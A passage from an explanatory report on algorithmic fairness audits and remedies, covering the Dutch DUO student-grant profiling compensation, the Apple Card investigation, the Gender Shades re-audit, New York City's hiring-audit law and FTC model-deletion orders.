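The €61 million often quoted as compensation is the total for the first column. It includes DUO's running costs, and most of the students' share repays money that DUO should not have taken or withheld. Ministry officials counted 10,325 cases, so the average repayment is about €4,600.

Up to 4,000 more students had visits during trials between 2009 and 2012. DUO has no reliable list of them, so they must come forward themselves. The other students should receive an offer without applying.

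Payment has been slow. DUO made the first repayments in September 2025, more than two years after the news reports, and a student it fined in 2012 could wait 16 years to get the money back. DUO also handles the compensation claims itself, although students had asked whether it could judge the claims objectively. Partly for this reason, the ministry has set aside €4 million for independent legal help.

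### What the audits could not do alone

PwC did not judge whether the checks were lawful or what damage they had caused. That would have required reviewing individual files, which was outside its assignment. Students needed several other things besides PwC's findings to receive a payment.

On 29 October 2024, a court in Overijssel ruled in one student's appeal that DUO had obtained its evidence unlawfully, because the selection process discriminated. DUO had no other evidence, so the court annulled its decision. DUO could not collect new evidence either, because visiting an address today cannot show who lived there in 2014. The ministry concluded that the other cases would end the same way.

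Most of those cases were closed, however, and Dutch law normally treats a decision as final if the person lost an appeal or never filed one. DUO must reconsider a closed case if the student presents new facts that they could not have raised earlier. The minister reasoned that the discrimination had come to light only through the two audits and that the government's apology was therefore a new fact. This reopened cases that students had lost or never contested, which was probably the most valuable result of the audits for them.

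The government also knew whom to pay, because DUO was a single public body with a record of nearly everyone it had penalised and how much it had taken. A company whose tool screened job applicants for hundreds of employers might have no such record. DUO's early trials show the problem this creates, since it had no list of the students involved.

Waiting for the courts would also have been expensive. In October 2024, officials estimated in *Nota ter ondertekening met vijftal technische wijzigingen in Kamerbrief vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs* (2024) that running costs would be €14 million if DUO reversed all decisions itself, €18 million if it waited for each student to ask, and €28 million if it waited for judges. The estimates were rough, since a memo from the previous month had put the costs at €30–60 million. But the ranking makes sense, because DUO can process thousands of similar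 reversals together, while every lawsuit needs its own lawyers and paperwork.

The ministry did not need new funding because it had money left from a fund for reintroducing basic grants. Officials still described acting before the courts did as a political choice. Bruins told parliament that he did not want a government that made students sue for their rights. Another minister with the same audits and a tighter budget could have waited for the courts.

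### A finding about a group and a claim by one person

An audit for unequal treatment compares groups, but a court or compensation office usually has to decide about one person. Suppose an unfair rule flags 8% of one group and 4% of another that is similar in every relevant way. With 1,000 people in each group, it flags 80 people in the first and 40 in the second. If the rule had treated the first group like the second, it would have flagged only 40 of them, so the other 40 flags are excess:

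Excess share = (8% − 4%) ÷ 8% = 50%

The auditor can show that half the flags in the first group are excess but cannot identify which ones. All 80 people can truthfully say that the rule was unfair to their group, but none can prove from these figures that a fair rule would not have flagged them. Civil courts in many countries require a claim to be more likely true than not, and a probability of exactly 50% falls just short of that standard.

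The flagging rate in this example is twice as high for one group as for the other, which is also the ratio that Algorithm Audit measured in DUO's automated scoring. A larger ratio makes an individual claim stronger:

Excess share = 1 − (1 ÷ ratio)

The formula gives about 84% for the ratio of 6.2 at the manual selection stage. But it assumes that the groups are otherwise alike, and DUO's groups were not. For example, students of Dutch origin may have lived more often in student houses, which DUO's staff skipped. A court would have to decide whether skipping those houses was part of the unfairness or a legitimate reason for some of the gap.

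A student flagged because of an unfair rule may still have broken the rules on grants, so an excess flag is not necessarily a false accusation. Algorithm Audit could not establish whether students with a migration background misused the grant more often, because the random samples were too small. It also could not link any student's origin to their case, because the data from Statistics Netherlands were group totals. According to Holstege and colleagues, reliable outcomes existed for only 3,179 students whom DUO had reviewed by hand, out of almost 299,000 in the two years they studied.

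An organisation that kept its data can sometimes narrow the uncertainty by running old cases through a fairer rule and identifying the people whom that rule would not have flagged. However, two equally fair rules may flag different people, so the result depends on which rule the organisation picks. DUO could have recalculated its risk scores this way, but not its staff's decisions, which PwC found impossible to reproduce.

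### How a remedy can respond

A government or court can pay everyone the rule affected, reopen every case, or make the organisation prove its decision was right. The Dutch government used parts of each.

**Paying everyone** avoids the need to identify the excess cases. In the example above, it means paying 80 people to be sure of reaching 40. Both Dutch ministers accepted that some of the money would go to students who had committed fraud. Bruins called this undesirable but argued that the evidence against them was as unlawful as the evidence against the others. The scheme also covers students of Dutch origin, which is defensible because the same unproven criteria had selected them too. Paying everyone also means DUO doesn't have to ask students about their ethnicity to compensate them for discrimination.

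A flat sum can be too small for the people who suffered most. Many former students told the ministry that the penalties had caused them mental health problems, and €2,000 may not cover the consequences of a debt that ended someone's studies. Students who accept the money must sign a settlement giving up any further claim.

**Reopening every case** can produce a more accurate result if good evidence survives. Penalised students who want more than the flat €2,000 may ask DUO to assess their individual losses, but they must prove the damage, give up the flat offer for good and risk receiving less. The ministry expects most to take the flat offer. Students who had a visit but no penalty cannot ask for this assessment, because the ministry assumes they suffered no further loss.

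**Shifting the burden of proof** uses the group finding to raise a presumption that the organisation must rebut. Under the EU's Racial Equality Directive, once a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the other side has to prove that it did not discriminate. This approach is more precise than paying everyone because a company with good records might win some cases, although DUO would probably have lost all of its cases.

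These rights help people less if they have nowhere to use them. In *Motie van de leden Bamenga en Soepboer* (2024), two Dutch members of parliament pointed out that the Dutch equal treatment act exempts unilateral government decisions, so people could not take complaints about them to the national human rights institute. They could sue, but some students had needed years to win in the highest administrative court. Amnesty International's *Roekeloze risicoprofilering* (2024) devotes a section to the lack of active investigation in these court proceedings.

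### What keeps findings from claimants

The Dutch students could use the audits because the ministry sent them to parliament, which published them. Holstege and colleagues note that audited organisations often have no duty to publish. SafeRent's settlement also imposes no such duty. If an audit is unpublished, someone who suspects discrimination may have to pay for another one to get the same information.

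Legal privilege can keep an audit report secret even during a lawsuit. It protects confidential communications between lawyers and their clients, so a company that expects to be sued may have its lawyers commission the audit. The protection is useful because people who fear disclosure may not ask for frank advice. In American law it generally doesn't cover the underlying facts, so a claimant can still demand the decision records and hire an expert to analyse them, though this mainly helps people who can afford lawyers and experts.

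The Dutch ministry withheld some material on similar grounds. It blacked out many legal passages in its published memos, citing "litigation interest", and did not share the state lawyer's advice even with other ministries because some cases were still pending. This did the students little harm, because the audits were public and the minister had told parliament that he expected to lose in court. If a company withheld the audit itself, a claimant might not know there was anything to sue over.

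DUO had sent its three criteria to parliament over a decade earlier, so trade secrets were not an obstacle. A private company that supplies the software may refuse to disclose how the software weighs each factor, or agree to show only a court-appointed expert. A summary of error rates by group would reveal much less about the product and might be enough to support a claim.

Many people never ask for a report because they don't know a system was involved. DUO's criteria were public, but each student saw only their own visit and fine. PwC reports that a search of 11 years of objections and appeals found only two that raised profiling or the way DUO selected students. Before the audits, students tended to win on faults visible in their own cases, such as the use of inspectors without legal authority.

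Even people who receive a remedy may not learn the reason for it. Erasmus Magazine's *Repayment of unjust DUO fines could take years* (2025) reports that DUO's letter to students about repayment referred to an unjust decision but didn't mention discrimination. A student who reads only the letter might think the fine was a clerical error and see no reason to claim anything else.

*Who Audits the Auditors?*, a 2022 survey by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, found that few auditors checked whether a system gave people a way to report harm, though the profession was then at an early stage. PwC did check this at DUO two years later. It found that students could object only by post and that nobody had digitised the objections, so staff could not easily look for patterns. PwC recommended an online form, which would be easier for students and might reveal the next problem sooner. By November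 2024, DUO was working on one but warned that it would take a long time.

### What regulators do with the findings

A regulator can turn an auditor's measurement into a legal conclusion. PwC had declined to judge whether DUO's checks were lawful. The Dutch data protection authority investigated them itself and, according to Computable, concluded that they were unlawful because the criteria had no objective justification and indirectly discriminated against students with a migration background. A penalty or court claim can be based on that conclusion, whereas someone would still have to decide whether a ratio of 2.0 breaks the law.

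Regulators also use audits to verify fixes, as the US Justice Department did with Guidehouse's reports on Meta. Sometimes an investigation clears the system.

### The Apple Card investigation

In November 2019, customers complained on Twitter that the Apple Card, a new credit card, discriminated against women. One said that Goldman Sachs, which issued the card and decided who got credit, gave women lower credit limits and unfairly refused them accounts, according to Goodwin's *New York DFS Finds Credit Card Underwriter Not in Violation of ECOA* (2021). The New York State Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks in the state, opened an investigation.

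The department had far better evidence than the people complaining. Crowdfund Insider's *New York State Department of Financial Services Determines Apple Goldman Sachs Did* (2021) reports that the department examined lending data on about 400,000 New York applicants and several thousand pages of records and written answers from the two companies. It also interviewed witnesses and applicants. A married couple with different credit limits can compare only two decisions, and may not know everything the bank knew about each of them.

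In March 2021 the department announced that it had found no evidence of unlawful discrimination. Orrick's *NYDFS finds credit card underwriting showed no evidence of wrongdoing* (2021) specifies that the finding covered both disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their sex, and disparate impact. Some coverage made the finding sound narrower. Banking Dive wrote that Goldman Sachs had not "intentionally" discriminated, which describes only disparate treatment.

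The finding covers only applicants in one state, and the department measured the bank against fair lending law, which allows lenders to consider credit history. If a woman has a short credit history because earlier loans were in her husband's name, a lender that gives her a lower limit because of it may be acting lawfully, though she has good reason to think the outcome unfair. Linda Lacewell, who led the department, said the inquiry was a reminder of continuing disparities in access to credit and that the laws on credit scoring and discrimination needed strengthening.

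A bank can treat women and men alike across 400,000 applications and still make a mistake on one woman's application. A way to challenge the decision may help her more than the statistical result. The department criticised the companies' customer service and lack of transparency. Although the central accusation failed, the complaints did lead to a practical improvement. The department noted that the companies had dropped a rule that made approved applicants wait six months before appealing their credit terms.

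Lawyers still saw a need for banks to be careful after this outcome. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Fair Lending*, a law firm memo, discussed it alongside a new federal rule on sex discrimination in credit, under the heading of a "renewed emphasis" on the subject. The investigation probably raised confidence in the card more than a commissioned audit could have, because the department could demand the data and had no stake in clearing the bank.

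### Negative opinions under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires a yearly independent audit of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These commissioned audits take place whether or not anything has gone wrong. The auditor checks whether the company meets the Act's obligations, such as assessing and reducing the risks its service creates, and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative.

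If the audit result is not fully positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The company has one month to adopt a report explaining how it will carry them out. It may reject a recommendation, but must give its reasons and describe any alternative measures it has taken. It must send the audit report and its own report to the European Commission and a national regulator. It must also publish both within three months of receiving the audit, although it may remove confidential information from the published versions.

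The Commission can use a negative opinion as a reason to ask for more information or open an investigation, but it must establish a breach itself before it can impose a fine, which may reach 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover. It can also open an investigation without a negative opinion. Its first fine under the Act, €120 million against the social network X in December 2025, came from an investigation it had opened two years earlier, before any platform had published one of these audits.

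If a company has broken one of the special obligations for the largest services, the Commission must require a plan to fix the breach, which must include an independent audit of whether the company carried out the plan.

The Act also lets users seek compensation for losses caused by a breach. A published negative opinion could help them show that a platform had failed in its duties. They would still have to prove their loss and show that the failure caused it, and most have no equivalent of DUO's list of names and amounts.

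## Whether audits lead to lasting change

DUO's repayments concern fraud checks that ended in 2023, so they don't show whether the agency's new checks are fairer or whether other agencies have changed theirs. People who call an audit successful may mean any of four outcomes, and each needs different evidence.

| Outcome | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The organisation fixes the fault | The same test, run before and after the audit |
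| The fix lasts | Further tests of later versions, including some after outside pressure has ended |
| The fix spreads to other products or firms | Tests of those products and firms, also before and after |
| Fewer people suffer harm | Counts of what happened to people, compared with what would have happened without the audit |

A company's announcement that it has fixed a fault is weak evidence even of the fix, because the company chose the test. A re-audit by outsiders is much stronger evidence.

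### Gender Shades and its re-audit

In May 2017, for the study *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. The products were made by IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product is called Face++. The researchers needed only black-box access because they compared each product's answers with the correct ones.

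Gizmodo reported that IBM's product and Face++ each misclassified about 35% of dark-skinned women, but fewer than 1% of light-skinned men. Earlier tests could easily have missed this, because dark-skinned women made up only 7.4% of one existing collection of faces and 4.4% of another. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own collection from portraits of members of parliament. In it, 44.6% of the people were women and 46.4% had darker skin.

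The auditors sent the companies the results in December 2017, with the company names removed, and published the names in February 2018. They borrowed this procedure from computer security, where researchers warn a software maker about a flaw before announcing it.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test on 21 August 2018. They used the same photographs and added two companies that the first study had not covered, Amazon and Kairos. The error rates for darker-skinned women were as follows:

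| Company | Named in the first audit | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5% |

All three named companies had released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about 190. Their products also became more accurate overall, so they didn't improve for darker-skinned women by getting worse for other groups. Amazon and Kairos made no errors on lighter-skinned men.

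This is good evidence that the named companies reduced the fault. Outsiders measured it twice in the same way, and the companies had not received the photographs, so they couldn't have trained their products on them.

IBM's own figures show why repeat audits have to use the same method. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on a similar collection of faces, about a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini measured. It had counted only the answers its product gave with more than 99% confidence. Comparing IBM's figure with the 34.7% from 2017 would suggest that the company had removed nine-tenths of the errors, but Raji and Buolamwini's measurement shows that it had removed about half.

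The researchers also left out photographs in which a product failed to detect a face, so a product that missed more of the difficult faces would have had a lower error rate without getting any better at classifying them.

### Why the re-audit does not prove causation

The named companies did far better in 2018 than the unnamed ones, which makes it tempting to credit the audit. The usual way to estimate its effect would be:

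Effect of the audit = fall in errors at named companies − fall in errors at unnamed companies

Errors fell by 17.7 percentage points at IBM, 19.3 at Microsoft and 30.4 at Face++, the companies named in the audit. The researchers had not tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so the change in their error rates is unknown. If those rates were also falling quickly, the named companies might have improved just as much without the audit.

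The 2018 figures put a rough limit on this possibility. IBM improved least of the three and still halved its error rate. If Amazon had also halved its rate, it would have started with an error rate of about 63%, worse than chance, so it probably improved less than the named companies did. Kairos would have started at 45%, which is poor but possible.

Even if the named companies improved more, the audit may not be the reason. Raji and Buolamwini chose the two extra companies deliberately, adding Amazon because police forces used its product and Kairos because it had responded publicly to *Gender Shades*. The audit had therefore already affected Kairos, and Amazon may have been slower to improve for reasons unrelated to being left out of the audit.

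Some direct evidence links *Gender Shades* to the updates by IBM and Microsoft. Both companies referred to the paper when they announced their new versions, which came within months of the researchers' warning. But a company already planning an update would have had good reason to present it as a response to criticism.

Researchers could run a stronger study by testing, say, 20 products, publishing the results for ten chosen at random, and testing all 20 again a year later. However, customers of the other ten would have to wait a year to learn about faults the researchers already knew of. The Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors used random assignment, so it provides stronger evidence about cause and effect than any of the AI cases, but only for factories.

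### Whether the improvement lasted, spread or reduced harm

The August 2018 test came only about two months after Microsoft and Face++ had released their new versions, so it could not show whether later versions kept the improvement. Nobody can check this for IBM now, because the company left the facial recognition market and shut down its product in June 2020, during widespread protests for racial equality in the United States. Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year. Microsoft said it would not let police use its product until Congress had regulated the technology.

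These decisions probably protected more people than the lower error rates did, but the audit was only one influence on them. Civil rights groups, Amazon shareholders and Kamala Harris, then a senator, had cited *Gender Shades* in letters to companies or federal agencies. The letters kept attention on the findings for much longer than most academic papers receive it. But the companies acted only when the protests came, more than two years after the study appeared.

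The evidence is mixed on whether improvements extended beyond the first audit. *Saving Face* (2020) tested several products on more than one task, using a different collection of faces. Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps between groups in gender classification, the task on which researchers had publicly audited them, and both had released updates after those audits. Amazon's result is encouraging because it suggests that a company left out of the first audit improved after a later one named it. But *Saving Face* also warns that audits may encourage companies to fix only the tasks that auditors test.

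A much larger study in 2019 examined another task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 facial recognition programs, a majority of the industry's, and found that they wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, depending on the program. The problem clearly hadn't disappeared, but the study can't show whether the gap was shrinking, because the institute had no comparable figures from before *Gender Shades*.

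None of these studies measured harm to people. A product with a lower error rate can still make more errors if customers use it more. Suppose a product misclassifies 35% of dark-skinned women and is used on 1,000 of them, making 350 errors. If an update cuts the rate to 17% and customers then use it on 3,000 of them, it makes 510 errors.

Fixing a product can also cause new harm. IBM built Diversity in Faces, a collection of photographs from Flickr, to address the faults that *Gender Shades* had found. The people who uploaded the photographs could not have consented to this use.

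A fix is easier to check when the company drops the faulty software altogether. Twitter once used a program to choose which part of a photograph to show in a preview. Verma and colleagues recount that independent researchers and the company's own team both confirmed that it favoured white faces, and Twitter stopped using it for most previews. Users could then see whether their photographs were still cropped, without waiting for a re-audit.

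### Which audits had consequences

*Gender Shades* was unusually influential. For *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and examined examples of audits by journalists, civil society groups, law firms, consultancies and government bodies. They looked for documented consequences, such as a changed algorithm, a new policy or a fine, and found them for only some of the audits.

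Audits by journalists had the most impact. One investigation led to the end of a liver transplant allocation algorithm that had favoured rich patients in cities. Civil society groups also achieved a good deal, often by going to court. Foxglove, a non-profit legal organisation in the United Kingdom, helped to overturn an algorithm that had set pupils' exam grades, and stopped the Home Office using another to sort visa applications.

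Government auditors can impose penalties if the law allows it. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data. But Birhane and colleagues note that regulators' audits tend to examine procedures more than results.

The effects of academic audits were often unclear when the audits came out. Academics usually aimed to publish a paper and rarely demanded a specific change. Only 14% of the summaries of their studies of particular products, models or algorithms used the word "accountability".

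The effects of consultancies' audits were also hard to judge. After ORCAA audited HireVue, the company said it would stop analysing candidates' faces. But the announcement also followed a complaint to the FTC by the privacy group EPIC, so the audit may have had little to do with the decision.

This ranking of auditors is less reliable than it looks. For journalism, Birhane and colleagues concentrated on two prominent outlets, ProPublica and The Markup, which probably had more influence than most. They also counted many kinds of effect, including press coverage, which journalists produce by definition. A consultancy, by contrast, may persuade a client to fix a serious fault but be unable to disclose it. The difference between journalists and consultancies may therefore be partly due to how much of their influence outsiders can see.

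Birhane and colleagues concluded that audits had more effect when they named a particular system and asked for a particular change. Whether the audit took place before or after release mattered less. They also think that an auditor's relationships with the people affected, and with those able to act, influence the outcome more than refining the measurements does. These conclusions come from a comparison of cases. Auditors who make specific demands may also tend to choose organisations that are likely to give in, which could explain part of the difference.

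### New York City's hiring law: publication without a duty to act

New York City's Local Law 144 tests what happens when unfavourable audit results are published but no one has to respond. Since July 2023, it has applied to employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must examine the tool every year, and the employer must post a summary on its website and tell candidates about the tool. Employers need an audit even if their tool has never failed, so the law shows how publication works in general rather than how companies react after a scandal.

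The auditor reports an impact ratio for each group, the same comparison of selection rates used in the four-fifths rule. The rule's threshold is 0.8, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer whose tool scored 0.3 could comply by publishing that figure and could keep using the tool, although it might face a lawsuit under other discrimination laws. Legislators expected applicants to avoid unfair employers and employers to choose fairer tools to protect their reputations.

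*Auditing Work* (2024) draws on interviews held in the second half of 2023 with 16 auditors and other experts. Most auditors liked the law's aim but agreed that the law wasn't very effective. One called it "the first pancake", meaning a first attempt that was bound to turn out badly.

Some doubted that applicants could make much use of the results. Someone who needs a job can't tell from a published ratio whether a human recruiter would treat them better. An applicant who suspected discrimination would also find it very hard to prove.

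The law's scope was another problem. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Software companies and large employers had lobbied for a narrow definition. Two employers using identical software can reach different conclusions about whether they need an audit, and applicants have no formal way to challenge either decision.

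Auditors also struggled to get data. The law binds employers, but the companies that sell the tools often hold the records and sometimes refused to share them. One client had no data on applicants' sex and assumed that half were women. One auditor said it would be easy to pick records that would give "stellar results", but that his firm would not do so. A few auditors saw benefits, such as clients starting to discuss how they used AI.

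The researchers sent 42 interview invitations, and most of the people they interviewed earned their living from audit services. Applicants might have given a different account. But auditors had little to gain from describing their own market as ineffective, which makes their criticism more credible.

Wright, Muenster and colleagues, in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students check 391 employers for published audits in the first months of New York City's Local Law 144. The students found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

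Nobody can say how many of the others broke the law. Some may not have used an automated tool, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. An employer might also have obtained an audit but not published it, because a bad result could help someone sue. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the rules. They conclude that the published audits can't show whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to detect.

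*Auditing the Audits*, a 2025 review by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, covers 116 audits in 44 reports. The researchers spent hundreds of hours searching for every audit published up to early November 2024, and found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. That seems to conflict with the finding of Wright and colleagues that 96% of ratios in their smaller collection were above 0.8. But a typical report in that collection contained about 30 ratios. If each had a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, and the chances were independent, the probability of at least one low ratio would be:

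1 − 0.96^30 ≈ 71%

Both figures can therefore be accurate. An employer could be right that nearly all its ratios were above the threshold, and a critic could also be right that the tool had fallen short for some group.

Missing data make even the good impact ratios doubtful. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 45 of the 100 applicants known to be women. The women's impact ratio is then 45% ÷ 50% = 0.9. But if another 50 applicants did not state their sex, and all of them were women the tool rejected, the true selection rate for women would be 45 ÷ 150 = 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6.

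Gerchick and colleagues repeated this calculation for every audit that gave enough information. In the worst case, where all the missing applicants belong to one group, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They accept that this is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

Some audits hardly described the tool. The law allows auditors to use test data if there are too few real applicants, and one audit used scores from a random number generator. Random scores usually look fair, whatever the real tool does. Auditors may also combine data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that includes data on few or none of its own applicants. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to share some underlying results.

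The researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023, even though the audits are meant to be yearly. Some employers had replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address. Some of the new reports appeared to use data from the same period as the old ones, and many didn't list the version of the tool. A better ratio in 2024 could therefore reflect a fairer tool, different applicants or a different choice of data.

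DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises an audit by New York State's comptroller, who examined how New York City enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged the enforcement ineffective. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed published audits from 32 companies and identified one problem, but the comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations.

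All 32 companies had published something, so neither review covered employers that had published nothing. The city relied on complaints to find those employers, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that staff told one test caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Under these conditions, a low number of complaints is a poor indication of how many employers complied.

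The department replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread violations and that its resources were limited. It fully accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. But it declined to study why so few people complained, or to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for a complaint. It would not commit to investigating every potential violation the comptroller had found. Wright and colleagues had thought that the law gave the city no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the comptroller concluded that the city had this power and rarely used it.

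Enforcement may become stricter. The department got a new commissioner, Sam Levine, in early 2026, along with more money and staff. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), advice to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement in general. Stricter enforcement of Local Law 144 would produce more and better audits, but an employer could still publish a bad result and keep the tool.

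New York's experience shows that legislators can't count on publication alone to make employers change their tools. It doesn't prove that publication is useless, because the law combined a narrow definition, unreliable data and weak enforcement, and nobody measured hiring in a comparable city without such a law.

### Return visits, and what happens after an order expires

Public auditors sometimes go back to check whether anyone followed their advice. *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (McDonough, 2026) reports that the state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, re-examined the New York City government's use of AI and found that the city had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023. Such follow-ups show whether officials adopted a recommendation, but finding out whether it worked requires a separate measurement.

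Measuring a system again after a court order or settlement expires would be especially useful, because the organisation no longer faces the same penalty for letting the fault return. No such measurement has yet been published for the settlements and orders described in earlier sections. SafeRent and Earnest are still bound by theirs, Rite Aid has closed its stores, and the published reviews of Meta's housing advertisements stop well before court oversight was due to end.

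Such re-audits are probably rare elsewhere too, though no register records them. The auditor's contract and right to data end with the order, and by then the regulator has usually moved on to other cases. Outsiders would have to find their own money and rely on whatever access remains, which would sometimes be enough. The university researchers who tested Meta's system spent $20 on each advertisement, so repeating all 36 of their pairs would cost $1,440 in advertising, plus labor.

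When writing the order, a regulator could also require the organisation to preserve the test and the old results, and could set aside money for one more measurement a year or two after the order expires. The organisation would then have a reason to maintain the fix for longer, although it might still drop it after that last measurement.

### Conditions that accompany change

In several of these cases, change followed publicity. IBM, Microsoft and Face++ updated their products after researchers named them, and naming competitors together may have added commercial pressure. DUO stopped its selection process when news organisations reported on it, before either commissioned audit had begun. However, the evidence that publicity leads to change comes mostly from cases that became famous, and companies that ignored bad publicity are studied less. Local Law 144 led to published results, but there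 is no clear sign of improvement.

A repeatable measurement also seems to help, since it shows a company what to improve and lets outsiders check whether it did. Meta's housing targets and the *Gender Shades* photographs both provided one. But researchers can detect improvement only where they have such a measurement, so organisations may have made equally large changes in response to interviews or reviews of procedures without researchers detecting them.

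The case for giving somebody the power to impose consequences is somewhat stronger. Meta's system worked much better when an advertisement was labelled as housing, where a court could enforce the targets, than when it was labelled as employment or credit, though only one advertisement was tested. In the randomised Gujarat experiment, the factories that risked the heaviest penalties cut pollution most. But the regulator already had its powers over factories in both groups, so the experiment did not test the effect of those powers.

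Repeated checks can catch fixes that failed or were incomplete, and Guidehouse's later review confirmed that Meta had corrected its sampling fault. Repeated checks achieved much less under New York's hiring law, where employers could change the data from year to year and delete the earlier report. No study has compared similar AI systems with and without a scheduled re-audit, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

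## Other remedies: deletion, bans, withdrawal and compensation

Under New York City's hiring law, an employer can publish an unfavourable audit and keep using the tool. Some critics think audits in general carry the same risk and can even help keep a faulty system in use. They often prefer remedies that stop the system or compensate the people it harmed.

### The audit-washing argument

The critics' argument has three premises and a conclusion:

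1. An audit produces information.
2. Information does not itself repair harm.
3. A company can use the audit to keep a system running.
4. An audit on its own may therefore delay a better remedy.

Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu, in their paper on audit-washing for the German Marshall Fund, warn that a poor audit can excuse the harms it was supposed to reduce, and they call for better audits. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, went further in 2023. It objected to making audits the centre of AI policy, arguing that they take attention away from firm rules on what companies may do.

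The German Marshall Fund paper and the AI Now Institute both give reasons to doubt that audits always produce useful information. The paper recounts that Google submitted a privacy assessment suggesting perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against several of its services in the same period. The institute adds that auditors have no agreed definition of harm, and notes that Cathy O'Neil, whose firm audited HireVue, said she would never audit Facebook because its harms were too diffuse. Defenders of audits can reply that a narrower question gets a better answer, and the institute partly agrees. It contrasts broad audits with regulators' inspections, such as the Australian competition authority's examination of the travel website Trivago, which test a company against a clear legal standard and usually draw on other evidence, including executives' testimony.

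Defenders of audits argue that the information they produce leads to repairs that would not otherwise happen, though few would claim that information repairs harm by itself. Johnson and colleagues found that large audits, such as *Gender Shades*, were highly effective at prompting decisions to abandon an algorithm. Even the AI Now Institute credits third-party audits with galvanising campaigns against harmful AI. In the Netherlands, the audits of DUO helped to reopen cases that students had already lost.

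The claim that companies use audits to keep systems running has some support. The AI Now Institute argues that large companies can easily absorb the cost of audits, and that industry objects to them less than to bans. In 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce told Congress that it was "premature to get into prescriptive regulation" and endorsed voluntary frameworks. After Facebook's civil rights audit, the journalist Casey Newton wrote that the auditors' proposals would put "an extra person in every meeting" to mention civil rights but otherwise leave the company much as it was.

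But industry's preference for audits doesn't prove that they are ineffective. A regulator can also suspend a system while auditors examine it, as California did with Cruise's robotaxis, and the company then has no reason to prolong the audit. Goodman and Trehu themselves propose specifying who conducts an audit, what they examine, why, and how.

An audit may delay a remedy, but no study has compared similar failures with and without an audit to see which were remedied sooner. Delay can also prevent a mistake. If New York had penalised Goldman Sachs based on the first complaints about the Apple Card, it would have punished a bank that the state's own investigation later cleared.

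The critics' argument is most convincing when a system would be objectionable even if it worked perfectly, because an audit of its accuracy would not address the objection. *The Injustice of Fairness* (Davis and Williams, 2026) makes a related case for repair and redress instead of further attempts to make algorithms fair.

### What the alternatives add

| Remedy | What it does that an audit cannot | What it may leave undone |
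|---|---|---|
| Model deletion | Takes away a model built with unlawfully obtained data | People already harmed receive nothing |
| Time-limited ban | Stops a use even if the owner objects | The fault can return when the ban ends |
| Withdrawal | Ends an organisation's use of the system | Past decisions stand, and others may still use the system |
| Compensation | Pays people for their losses | The system keeps running |
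| Liability | Makes someone legally responsible, which gives them a reason to prevent harm | Claimants must first prove their case |

### Model deletion

The FTC first ordered a company to delete its models in 2019, in its case against Cambridge Analytica. Before then, according to Goland's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024), a company that broke data collection laws only had to delete the data and possibly pay a fine. It could, for example, delete customers' photographs but keep a facial recognition model it had trained on them.

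The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had misled customers about facial recognition and had kept the photographs of people who closed their accounts. The agency's order, which *America's Next "Stop Model!"* (Hutson and Winters, 2022) dates to May 2021, required Everalbum to delete the models it had developed from customers' photographs. In 2022 the FTC reached a similar settlement with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over a weight-loss app for children, alleging that the company had collected children's data without proper parental consent. WW had to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it, and pay a $1.5 million penalty.

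Model deletion suited both cases because the companies had gained from data they should not have had. It also meant the FTC did not have to put a price on a loss of privacy. The legal scholar Margot Kaminski reviews the debate over the remedy in *AI Disgorgement or AI Recalls* (2025), published in the online journal Jotwell. She notes that in 2021 the Supreme Court removed one of the FTC's ways of making companies hand over past profits. Two commissioners may have promoted model deletion partly to replace it.

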